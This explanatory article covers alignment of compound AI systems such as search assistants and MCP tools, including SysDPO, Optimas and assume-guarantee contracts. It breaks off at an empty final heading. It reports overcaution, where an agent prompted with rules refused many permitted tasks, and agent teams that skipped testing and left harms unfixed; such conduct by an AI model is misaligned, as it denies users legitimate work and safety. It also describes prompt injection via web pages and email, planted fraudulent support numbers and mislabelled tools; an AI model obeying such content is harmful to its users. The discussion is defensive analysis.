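# Alignment of compound AI systems with components their developers do not control

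## What a compound AI system is and which parts its developer controls

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting parts, such as a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text), a search engine and tools. ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and the AI answers in Google Search are compound systems when they look something up before replying. The assistant developer, the organisation that assembles the parts and offers the assistant to users, rarely owns every part. Another company may run the search engine or the model, and the web pages belong to their publishers. The user still sees a single answer, and a fault in any part can affect it.

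*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey, traces the term "compound AI system" to a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. In that post, Matei Zaharia and colleagues observed that better results were increasingly coming from systems of parts rather than from language models alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) credits them with defining these as systems that "tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components".

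*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) uses training to distinguish a compound system from a single model. A language model has many internal layers, but it counts as one model because a single training process sets them all together. A system is compound if it also contains something that the model's training did not produce, such as a search engine or even a template that rewords the user's question before the model reads it. For questions of alignment, it helps to use "component" broadly, for any part that shapes the system's behaviour, including a model, a prompt, a search index, a ranking, a tool or a single web page.

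Developers add search to assistants because a model's knowledge stops roughly where its training data stops, and search supplies what came later. Schiestle and Imbrie add that extra components improve results on tasks the model can already do and let the system do tasks the model could not do at all. They also describe developers building a component's job into the model itself. For instance, prompts that asked models to reason step by step led to OpenAI's o1, which learned to do so in training. Training cannot replace search for current facts, because a training run cannot include changes made to a page after it ends.

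Lee and colleagues also define a system mathematically, as Φ = (G, F), where G is a graph whose arrows show which component feeds which, and F is the set of operations the components perform. Each component turns an input X into an output Y = f(X; Θ), where Θ stands for its settings, such as a model's weights or a prompt's wording. Which arrows are active depends on the question, so a request for a poem may never reach the search engine. Improving the system means searching for the Φ with the highest average score on a set of test questions. This assumes that the developer can adjust the components and that they do not change afterwards. Neither assumption holds for an outside component, one that the developer uses but cannot change. Its owner sets f and Θ and may alter them suddenly, after which earlier test scores no longer describe the current system.

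### One question through a search assistant

Take a user who asks: "What is the support telephone number for my printer?"

The model can answer from training or search the web. *Web search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists what prompts Claude to search, including details of organisations and products that might have changed. A support number is one such detail. The developer can use the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of every conversation, to encourage or discourage searching.

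The system then usually rewrites the user's question before sending it to the search engine. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries, and may add saved facts about the user or a general location inferred from their internet address. The query can include the make of the printer if the assistant has saved it, but may otherwise be as vague as the question. Microsoft says its Copilot builds a short query from a few words of the prompt. Google's system generates several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out in its guide for website owners. For the printer, these might cover the maker's helpline, contact page and warranty service.

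The search service matches the queries against its index, a stored record of pages that its software has already visited. It then ranks the matches, and low-ranked pages may never reach the model because its input can hold only a limited amount of text. Some assistants then open the pages themselves. OpenAI's hosted search, which other companies can build into their products, lets reasoning models open a page and look for a passage within it. It also has a setting that restricts the search to stored copies, which may predate the printer company's current number.

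The selected text then goes into the model's input with the question and the system prompt. Finding documents and adding their text to the input before the model answers is called retrieval, and the whole method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude also writes and runs code that filters the results and keeps only what seems relevant, so a page that ranked high enough to be selected can still be removed before the model reads it.

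Finally, the model writes the answer, with links to its sources. These links are useful, but OpenAI tells developers that the model often consults more pages than it cites, so a page can inform an answer without being listed under it. OpenAI's help page for users warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source. Opening the source can confirm that a telephone number matches the one on the page, but users have to call the number to find out who answers.

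### Adding a tool call

A tool is an external program the model can call, such as a booking service or a database. Suppose the user then asks whether the printer is still under warranty. The answer isn't on any public page, but the model might find it in the manufacturer's database. ChatGPT's restaurant search works similarly, showing available tables from OpenTable, Resy or Yelp.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI assistants to tools, which saves developers the work of connecting each assistant to each tool separately. It has spread quickly, and in July 2026 its makers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

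*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol standard, describes the exchange. The assistant's software requests a list of tools from the tool operator's server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs. The model reads the entries and selects a tool, such as a warranty lookup that takes a serial number. The assistant's software sends the call, the server returns a result, and the result goes into the model's input, as the web pages did.

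A tool's operator writes the description that the model relies on when selecting tools, and the list of tools may change over time. The operator can also label a tool as read-only. But a server can attach that label to a tool that deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the protocol requires assistants to distrust such labels unless they trust the server. A schema for results can catch a warranty date that is missing or in the wrong format, but not a false date in the right format.

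### Who controls what

A developer's control over this chain depends on which parts it builds and which it rents. The table shows a common arrangement in which a small firm builds a printer-help assistant on a rented model and uses the model supplier's web search.

| Component | Who sets it | Developer's control | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Assistant developer | Change | Writes the full text |
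| Language model | Model supplier | Choose | Picks among the models on offer |
| User's question | User | Observe | Receives it as typed |
| Rewritten queries | Language model | Observe | Can nudge them through the system prompt |
| Search service | Search supplier | Choose | Can also allow or block named sites |
| Ranking | Search supplier | Observe | Sees which addresses came back, without the reasons |
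| Web pages | Site owners | Observe | May see only an address, a title and a short extract |
| Amount of page text the model reads | Search supplier | Choose | Picks from preset levels |
| Outside tool | Tool operator | Choose | Connects it or leaves it out |
| Display of answer and citations | Assistant developer | Change | Must follow the supplier's rules on showing links |

The power to choose gives a developer useful control. OpenAI lets a developer list up to 100 sites that the search may use, or up to 100 that it may not. The printer firm could allow only manufacturers' own sites, which would exclude most strangers' pages. It still could not correct an outdated number on a manufacturer's page, and it would lose the independent sites that might have shown the newer one.

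Developers may be able to observe only part of what a component returns. Anthropic gives developers the text of search results in encrypted form. They can read each page's address, its title, when the site was last updated and, for citations, up to 150 characters of the cited passage. To investigate a wrong number, a developer would have to fetch the page again, and its owner may have edited it by then. Copilot users can at least see the exact query sent to Bing and the sources.

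A developer that owns more of the system's components has more control over it, but only up to a point. Google runs both the assistant and the search engine, and its AI answers draw on the same ranking systems as its ordinary results. Microsoft likewise owns both Copilot and Bing. Because these companies control the ranking, they can demote a bad page for every user at once, but the pages themselves still belong to others. Google cannot correct a telephone number on somebody else's site, and the site's owner can withdraw the page. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch that lets sites stay out of its AI answers altogether.

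No single party sees the whole chain, either. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each company typically sees and controls only the components it manages. They add that the boundaries between components depend on who is looking. A content-moderation service is one component to the developer who rents it, but a set of filters and review queues to the company that runs it. In their view, publishing a model's weights does not make the whole chain visible, because the software around the model can stay hidden. The table has the same limitation, since "ranking" is a single row only because the printer firm cannot see inside it.

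### Three kinds of error

A wrong telephone number can have three kinds of cause, each needing a different repair. The names below are not standard terms.

An inherited error is a false statement that the assistant repeats accurately from an outside component. For example, suppose a printer company moved its call centre last year and a forum page still shows the old number. The assistant makes an inherited error if it gives that number, even with a correct link to the forum.

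A synthesis error is a false statement that the assistant produces and that appears in none of its sources. For example, the company's contact page lists separate numbers for sales and support, and the assistant gives the sales number as the support line.

An interaction error appears only when components are combined, even though each one works as described. Say the user lives in France and browses through a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location, in this case Germany. According to OpenAI's help page, a VPN can affect the location ChatGPT infers. The assistant adds "Germany" to the query, the search engine correctly ranks the German support page first, and the model copies the phone number accurately. The user reaches a German helpline that may not serve French customers.

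Neumann and Singh give a more serious, hypothetical example. An employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report on what may have been a passing bad mood. The example can't show how often such failures happen, but it shows why testing each component separately could miss them.

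The usual check on a search assistant is to compare its answer with the page it cites. This catches the sales number but misses the forum's old number and the German helpline, because the cited pages do contain those numbers. Some errors don't fit neatly into one kind. If two pages disagree and the assistant repeats the wrong one, the error is inherited, but a better assistant would have noticed the conflict and mentioned it. The labels record where a falsehood entered the system, not who is legally responsible for it.

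### Mistakes, marketing and manipulation

The kinds of error don't explain why the outside content was bad. A web editor may have mistyped a digit, or the number may have been right until the company changed it. Neither case involves anyone trying to influence an assistant, and an up-to-date page from the manufacturer would correct both.

Commercial optimisation is harder to classify. An independent repair shop might design a page to rank well for "printer support" and list its own genuine phone number there. If an assistant then presents that number as the manufacturer's, it has made a synthesis error from a truthful page. Google encourages much of this optimisation work, including clear site structure and useful content, but its spam policy forbids creating pages for every variation of a query when the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Whether optimisation is acceptable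 therefore depends largely on its purpose, which neither a ranking system nor a language model can observe directly. Google says its AI features also rely on systems that block spam, but its guide gives no figures for how much spam gets through.

Deliberate manipulation occurs when someone places content to make the assistant fail its user. For example, a fraudster can publish a false support number and wait for calls, which has already caught real users of AI search. This takes no technical skill beyond getting a page to rank, and the assistant repeats the false number as it would any other error in its sources.

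Prompt injection is text in outside content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Model Context Protocol's March post explains that this happens because language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's own from those an attacker has hidden in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Unlike a false telephone number, which misinforms the user, an injected instruction can redirect the assistant, and how much harm follows depends on what else the assistant can do. The post cites software developer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when one assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. With web search alone, the printer assistant may meet only the second condition. If it is also connected to the user's email, it meets all three, even if nobody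 has altered the search engine, the email service or the model. The post therefore treats risk as a property of the whole session rather than of any one tool.

### What alignment means for such a system

Discussions of AI alignment often concern whether training gave a single model the right goals. The alignment of a compound AI system depends more broadly on whether the whole system does what its users and developer legitimately want, whatever its outside components supply. Even a very well-trained model can fail a user by passing on a disconnected telephone number from one of those components.

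The word "legitimately" is needed because some wants are improper. The printer firm may reasonably want its assistant to discuss only printers, but not to present a paid partner's number as the manufacturer's, and a user has no claim to an engineer's private mobile number. The phrase "whatever its outside components supply" sets the most demanding requirement, but it cannot mean that the answer must always be right. If every page the search returns lists the same disconnected number, no instruction to the model will produce the working one. The system can still prefer the manufacturer's own page, show where the number came from and how old that page is, and say when the sources disagree.

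## How desired behaviour can be specified for the whole system

A system-level specification states what the whole system should do and leaves open how each component contributes. For example, the printer assistant should give the user a working support number or admit that it could not find one. Companies publish written rules of roughly this kind for their assistants. Researchers have developed more exact forms, in which a developer either trains the system on judgements of its final answers or writes a condition that software can check. Both forms are harder to use when the developer cannot change some of the components.

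### Why good components can add up to a bad system

A compound system may still fail when each component meets its own specification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*. They asked a system for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier, with GPT-4 writing the captions and the image generator DALL-E drawing them. In one run, the captions described a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat. DALL-E followed each caption accurately, yet the pictures showed no clear progression. Another run, with a slightly annoyed, an angry and a furious cat, worked. Both sets of captions describe a cat getting angrier, so someone grading the captions alone would have had little reason to prefer the second.

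Preferences about the final output therefore do not easily translate into preferences about the parts. A user can say which set of pictures is better, but whether a caption is good depends on what the image generator does with it. Similarly, a three-word query from the printer assistant may work better than a full question on one search engine and worse on another.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a short mathematical proof of the same point for safety. It uses a sender that only ever sends one number, say 7, and a receiver that runs a dangerous program if it gets a 7 and otherwise does nothing. Each is safe alone, because the sender runs no programs and the receiver gets no messages, but when they are connected, the receiver gets a 7 and runs the dangerous program.

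A list of approved agents therefore cannot determine which pairs are safe. Suppose a pair were safe exactly when both members were on the list. The sender of 7 is safe with the receiver that waits for 8, and the sender of 8 is safe with the receiver that waits for 7, so all four must be on the list. But then the sender of 7 and the receiver that waits for 7 would count as safe together, even though that pair is unsafe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result, that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they can do, even if neither can reach it alone.

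These proofs show that dangerous combinations exist, but they don't show that such combinations are common. The receiver counts as safe alone only because nobody sends it messages. A tester could send it numbers, but there are infinitely many to try. Examining the whole system at once avoids this problem in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that if every agent has limited memory, a checker can always decide whether the group is safe, but their bound on the steps it may have to examine grows exponentially with the number of agents. The checker also needs to know how each agent behaves, which a search company is unlikely to disclose in full.

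An experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) suggests that the gap can be large in practice. They asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the finished program showed which goal the agents had prioritised. In some runs one agent worked alone, and in others a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model, divided the work.

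With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another. In the sepsis runs, team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program and to fix a harm they had noticed.

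The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with a safety lead, a programmer agent with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the document alone 15. The developer of an assistant can write such a document but cannot give anyone authority over another company's ranking. The experiment did not test this situation, since the researchers controlled every agent and used only Anthropic's models.

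### Why ordinary training stops at the text

If specifying each part is not enough, a developer might train the whole system at once on the quality of its final answers. A single neural network learns this way. The training software calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's internal numbers would change the error, then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. These rates of change are called gradients, and the software can calculate them only if every step between the numbers and the error responds smoothly to small changes.

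Gradients cannot be calculated through the text that components pass to each other, because text does not change by tiny amounts. For example, a search query either contains the word "official" or does not, and the search engine either returns a given page or does not. If the system then gives a wrong telephone number, the calculation cannot run backwards through the search engine to the model that wrote the query. It is also unclear which component caused the error.

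Lee and colleagues review 26 methods for getting round this problem. Some, such as TextGrad, use another language model to criticise the answer and pass written suggestions back through the system. These methods have worked in practice, but nobody has proved that repeated suggestions converge on a good system. Others score the system's performance numerically. Only six of the 26 list retrieval or tools such as web search among the components they handle, and most of the tests use standard benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and coding. The field has therefore concentrated on systems built from language models that the experimenter can adjust.

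### Training on preferences about final answers

Wang and colleagues adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training single models. In ordinary DPO, people or an automatic scorer compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The system-level version, SysDPO, also compares final answers but uses the comparisons to train several components.

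It represents the system as the kind of graph that Lee and colleagues use, but without loops. In a system of two language models, the first reads a request x and writes a draft y, and the second reads both and writes the answer z. The probability of the whole run is then a product:

p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) × p₂(z | x, y)

The vertical bar means "given". A larger system has one such factor for each output, conditional on whatever fed into it. Writing s for everything the components produced, the quantity that training tries to make small is:

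L = −E[ log σ( β log( p_θ(s⁺|x) / p_ref(s⁺|x) ) − β log( p_θ(s⁻|x) / p_ref(s⁻|x) ) ) ]

The run with the preferred final answer is s⁺, and the run with the rejected one is s⁻. The label θ marks the system in training, and "ref" marks a fixed reference copy, usually the system before training. E is an average over all the compared pairs, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training keeps the system to the reference. L falls when the preferred run becomes more likely than under the reference and the rejected run becomes less likely.

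The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each model contributes its own term, which depends only on the probability it gave to the text it produced. This solves the problem of the broken chain, because no gradient has to pass through the text. If the dataset contains only requests and final answers, a variant of the method generates a few likely drafts and adds up the probabilities over those.

Wang and colleagues prove that the version with recorded drafts can produce a system whose answers match people's preferences exactly, in the sense that stronger preferences correspond to larger differences in probability. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution, that every combination of draft and answer has some chance of appearing in the data, and that the reference treats all outputs as equally likely. No real system meets all of these conditions, so the theorem supports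 the method's aim but does not guarantee that a real system will achieve it.

The experiments covered two systems. In the first, a version of Llama 3 wrote captions for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had to produce three pictures showing a steady increase in some quality such as brightness. An automatic scorer supplied 6,000 preference comparisons. In the second, one small Qwen model drafted an answer to each question and another improved it. For 193 questions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with answers that the dataset marked as preferred.

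| What was trained | Picture sets in the right order | Question-answering win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 32% | 12.8% |
| Each component separately | Not reported | 16.6% |
| First component only, on system preferences | 65% | 16.0% |
| Second component only, on system preferences | 38% | 18.1% |
| Both together, on system preferences | 73% | 19.8% |

Joint training did better in both tests. In the question-answering test, it beat separate training by only 3.2 points, or about six questions out of 193. The gain was much larger in the picture test, but generating four sets and keeping the one with the best score reached 67% with no further training. This method would suit a developer who rents every component, provided it has a trustworthy way to score answers, which for a telephone number would mean already knowing the right one.

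### A frozen component drops out of the calculation

SysDPO's formula also shows what happens when a developer cannot train one of the components. Take a search assistant in which one model writes a query q, an outside search engine S returns documents d, and a second model writes the answer z:

p(s | x) = p₁(q | x) × p_S(d | q) × p₂(z | x, q, d)

The loss compares each run's probability under the trained system with its probability under the reference. Taking logarithms gives:

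log( p_θ / p_ref ) = log( p₁,θ / p₁,ref ) + log( p_S / p_S ) + log( p₂,θ / p₂,ref )

The search engine is the same in both systems, so the middle term is log 1, or zero, for both preferred and rejected runs.

The developer can train the other two models using only a record of what the search engine returned, without knowing the engine's probabilities, which its owner is unlikely to reveal. Training cannot change which pages the engine returns for a given query, so the other models can only compensate. The first might learn to add "official site" to its queries, and the second might learn to prefer a manufacturer's page to a forum. If every page lists the same disconnected phone number, training will encourage the system to admit doubt only if the people comparing answers prefer that to a confident wrong number, and they may not realise that the number is wrong.

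The theorem about matching preferences no longer applies either, because it requires a reference system in which all outputs are equally likely. A search engine is part of both the reference system and the trained system, and it strongly favours some pages.

How much the trainable parts can compensate for a fixed one depends on their position in the system. In the picture test, training only the caption writer brought the share of picture sets in the right order to 65%, because better captions could work around the image generator's tendencies. Training only the image generator brought it to 38%. The generator drew each picture from one caption, without the other two, so it could do little to repair a badly spaced set. A search assistant is better placed because it has trainable models on both sides of the search engine, but those models learn to fit the engine as it was when the developer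 collected the data.

A firm that rents its language model may be unable to train any part of its system. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the ratio of the probabilities a model assigns to an output after and before training. Without training, every ratio is 1, and the loss stays at log 2, about 0.69, whatever the data contain. The firm can still change its system prompt and a few settings, so it needs a method that works with those.

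### Giving each component its own score

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can adjust prompts, model weights, numerical settings and the choice of model. It gives each adjustable component a local reward, which scores that component's output. The scores should satisfy the condition that an output with a higher local reward than another also leads to a better final result on average.

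To learn the local reward for a query-writing model, Optimas runs the system up to that model and generates two queries. It then runs the remaining components several times on each query and averages the final scores. The query with the higher average becomes the preferred example, and a language model learns from many such pairs to predict which outputs will do better. Optimas then picks a component at random and tries to raise its local reward, for instance by rewriting its prompt. It keeps the change only if the whole system also does better on a small set of test questions. Because any change can alter what counts as a good output for other components, Optimas then updates the local rewards with new examples.

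Wu and colleagues' method improved all five systems they tested, which handled product recommendation, medical questions, biomedical search, questions that need several documents, and programming. On the multi-document questions, the score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 33.8 to 50.5, against 44.9 for the best competing method. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but their table gives about 10.6% if the comparison always uses the highest competing score, including that of the unimproved system.

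The local rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, while GPT-4o, asked to judge the same outputs from 20 examples, did no better than chance. In roughly one pair in five, a component would get a higher reward for the output that made the final result worse. The check on the whole system exists partly to catch such cases. Under certain conditions, the process provably settles at a point where no change to a single component would help. A better system might still exist, but reaching it would require changing two components at once, such as the query's format and the instructions for reading the results.

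Optimas gives no local reward to a component with no adjustable settings, because there is nothing to improve. The component still affects the scores of the components before it, since the trial runs pass through it. A query-writing model can therefore learn which queries work well with a particular search engine. SysDPO allows the same kind of compensation.

The method can do slightly more when a component has even one adjustable setting. In the multi-document system, the only adjustable feature of the retriever was the number of passages it returned, which could be 1, 5, 10 or 25. The medical system could choose among seven hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An assistant developer could realistically have this much control, but choosing between suppliers doesn't correct the faults of any of them. Nothing updates the local rewards after the optimisation ends, so the developer has to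 notice when a supplier changes its product and run the process again.

Both methods also require a way to score the final output. The tests had reference answers or automatic scorers, but a developer of a web search assistant often has neither for questions about recently changed facts, which are the ones that matter most.

### Stating what the system assumes

Software engineers have long had to build programs that depend on other people's code. One tool they use is the assume-guarantee contract, which requires a component or system to satisfy condition G if its surroundings satisfy condition A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies these contracts to AI agents that call tools. Under its definition, an agent meets its contract if everything it might do either satisfies G or happens when A is false.

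One example is an agent that issues refunds. The contract's assumption is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may refund, and its guarantee is that the agent never exceeds the authorised amount. In a version with a $42 limit, a checking program blocks a $50 refund. The assumption may refer only to things the agent does not decide, such as tool results, user input and permissions. A violation report can therefore separate bad information from bad behaviour, much like the distinction between inherited and synthesis errors.

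Contracts can also cover a whole sequence of actions. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a condition on its inputs and another on its results, then adds rules for the entire run. One rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. The agent could break this rule even if both tools worked perfectly, because the rule concerns the order in which the tools are used.

Xiao and colleagues tested their checker on simulated customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. With no rules in place, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but correctly blocked only 32% of forbidden ones. Putting the rules in its prompt raised blocking to 94%, but completion fell to 64% because the agent refused too many permitted tasks. With the checker, it completed 90% and blocked 98%. This is strong evidence that software can enforce a guarantee about an agent's actions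 when the rules are precise. But like the schema for warranty dates, the checker cannot verify that the information it receives is true.

For the printer assistant, A might be "the search returns the manufacturer's current contact page", and G "the answer gives the current support number". The probability of failure then has a simple upper limit. A failure happens either when A is false or when A is true:

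P(failure) = P(failure and A false) + P(failure and A true)

The first part cannot exceed P(A false). The second equals P(A true) × P(failure given A), which cannot exceed P(failure given A). Therefore:

P(failure) ≤ P(A false) + P(failure given A)

Suppose, for illustration, that the search misses the right page for 8% of questions, and that the assistant gets the number wrong 3% of the time when it has the page. Then at most 8% + 3% = 11% of answers fail, whether or not the two problems are independent.

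Even if the developer eliminated every mistake the assistant makes with good pages, the limit would fall only to 8%. To reduce failures further, the developer must either make A true more often, perhaps with a different search supplier, or make the assistant behave well when A is false. The second option would not lower the limit, because the formula counts every case where A is false as a failure. If the assistant always noticed and admitted that the page was missing, and this counted as success, the true failure rate would be 0.92 × 0.03, or about 2.8%.

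A contract requires nothing once its assumption A is false, so an assistant that invents a number whenever the right page is missing still meets it. The specification should therefore add a weaker guarantee that does not depend on A, such as always showing the source and never presenting a forum's number as the manufacturer's. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as the assumption becomes less true. This requires a measure of how far the situation is from the assumed one, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable measure for the meaning of language.

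### Why the assumption is hard to verify on the open web

A developer could get the 8% figure by taking a sample of questions, finding the true answers by hand and counting how often the search returned the right page. Estimating a rate near 8% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 700 questions. To check support numbers, someone would have to call the companies. This is practical to do once, but the result applies only to those questions, on those dates, with that version of the search engine.

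Any change to the pages or the ranking can make the estimate out of date. Bensalem and colleagues point out that replacing the language model also means estimating the probabilities again, and that the usual statistical guarantees assume trials are independent and similar, whereas each step an agent takes depends on what came before.

Fraudsters are a worse problem for the estimate, because they do not pick questions at random. If 8% of pages are wrong by accident, next month's rate will probably be similar. But a fraudster who learns that an assistant trusts a certain kind of page can produce more pages like it, aimed at the questions people ask most. The old estimate can't be used to predict how often those pages will fool the assistant.

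The assistant also cannot check A each time it answers. It can confirm that a page is on the manufacturer's site and lists a telephone number, but confirming that the number is current requires a better source, and an assistant that had one would not need the page. Developers can choose an assumption that is easier to check, for example by allowing only manufacturers' sites, but the assistant will then answer fewer questions. Some defences assume instead that at most a certain number of the retrieved pages are false, and the developer must then justify that limit.

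*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that any safety claim covers only the situations its analysis foresaw, so evidence can disprove the claim but never establish it absolutely. For a search assistant, writing down A may be more useful for the list of things someone must then keep checking than for the 11%.

### Why multiplying reliabilities can mislead

Developers may instead have a reliability figure for each component. Suppose the search finds a relevant page 90% of the time, the page is correct 95% of the time, and the model copies the number accurately 98% of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%, but only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the likelihood of the others.

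Without that assumption, the three figures give only a range. If the failures never overlap, they affect 10% + 5% + 2% = 17% of questions, and all three components work on the other 83%. Bensalem and colleagues use this sum as the most cautious of their limits. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 5% and the 2% both fall within the 10%, and the system works on 90% of questions.

The second case is better on average. But the overlapping failures might all concern discontinued printers, which few pages cover, most of them old. Owners of those printers would then get a wrong answer every time, while everyone else would get a right one. The developer could not tell this from either overall figure, 84% or 90%.

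Multiplying probabilities is much more dangerous when a system relies on agreement between sources. Suppose the assistant checks three pages, each with an 8% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about once in 2,000 questions. If two of the pages copied the third, all three would be wrong about once in 12. Using one language model for several checks creates a similar risk, because a weakness in the model can affect all of them.

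To calculate the exact chance that every part works, the developer must multiply the chance that the search works by the chance that the page is correct *given that the search worked*, and by the chance that the model copies accurately *given both*. A supplier's own tests rarely provide these figures, since they measure the supplier's product on the supplier's inputs. A model that copies numbers accurately from tidy test documents may do worse on the cluttered pages that a particular search engine returns.

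Even the cautious figure of 83% is only the chance that all three components work, and the user can still get the wrong phone number when they do. If a user in France were given the German helpline, the calculation would count it as a success because every component worked. To find such errors, a developer has to test the assembled system on complete questions and judge the answers users would receive.

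## What published behaviour rules say about outside content

The largest AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, and Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. Google's nearest equivalent, a set of policy guidelines for its Gemini app, first appeared on 25 July 2024. All four are written in ordinary language and cover a wide range of requests, so much of their guidance on outside content consists of a few general rules.

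### Obeying and believing

Outside content can mislead an assistant if it contains instructions or false claims. An assistant that never follows instructions in web pages would resist prompt injection but could still repeat a wrong support phone number.

The remedies also differ. A developer can tell a model to ignore every instruction from a web page and lose fairly little, but telling it to disbelieve every statement there would make search pointless.

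Some content contains no instruction but can affect an agent as if it did. For example, if a message states that a supplier's bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills may send money to the new account. A rule against obeying outside content would not clearly apply, because the agent would be following its user's instruction to pay the supplier.

### What each document asks of the model

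OpenAI resolves conflicts between instructions through what it calls the chain of command, in which each instruction's authority level determines its priority (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). The levels are, in order, root, system, developer, user and guideline, and no conversation can override root rules (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), tool results, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. This covers web pages, which reach the model as tool results, and messages from other agents that arrive the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, although the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties.

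The default has exceptions. A user can ask the model to follow the set-up steps on a manufacturer's page, which gives those steps the user's authority. Since October 2025, the model may also give relevant tool results implicit authority when this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This helps a programmer whose project files include instructions for contributors. However, the model now has to judge what the user would want rather than only notice where the text came from.

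The newest edition also has a section on using context, including memories, files and tool results. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should weigh how useful such material is against the risks, for example that it is outdated or misread. When something is unclear or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed.

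Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out whose instructions Claude should give weight to: those of its principals, who are Anthropic, the developers who build on Claude and the users. Claude should treat instructions in search results, documents and tool outputs, or from agents that are not principals, only as information. If another agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved the action. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

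Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reported that Microsoft's draft code of conduct applies to the company's in-house models. The 37-page draft is intended to guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal (September 2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, reported that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If a web page told the model to bypass a restriction to finish a booking, it would have to abandon the booking. The rule does not stop a model from repeating a wrong telephone number, because doing so bypasses no restriction.

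Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances among the outputs the app should avoid. Google published the guidelines after its AI summaries had advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza (Axios, *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*, 2024). The rule applies to the app's answer, so a harmful falsehood breaks it whether the model invented it or copied it from a page. That makes the rule closer to a system-level specification than the other rules, although it gives the model no method for spotting the falsehood.

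| Rule | Limits obeying outside content? | Limits believing it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tool results have no authority by default | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: consider whether context is outdated or misread | No | Yes |
| OpenAI: ask before paying to changed bank details | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| Anthropic: instructions from non-principals are information | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: be sceptical of unreliable websites | No | Yes |
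| Microsoft draft: fail a task rather than work around the rules | Only if obeying would break a rule | No |
| Google: avoid seriously harmful factual errors | No | Indirectly, through the answer |

The rules about obeying are more exact because a ranking can determine which instruction the model should follow, but not which statement is true. For example, a user outranks a web page, yet may be mistaken in insisting that the printer company's number has not changed. OpenAI revised its Spec in August 2026 partly to clarify how the model should handle false or unsupported premises.

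The model's own knowledge can't automatically take priority over outside content either. The model is almost certainly right that people should not eat rocks, but a telephone number it learned in training may well be out of date. The constitution asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with an official body. This is reasonable advice, but two careful readers could apply it to the same page and reach different answers.

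### Three difficult cases

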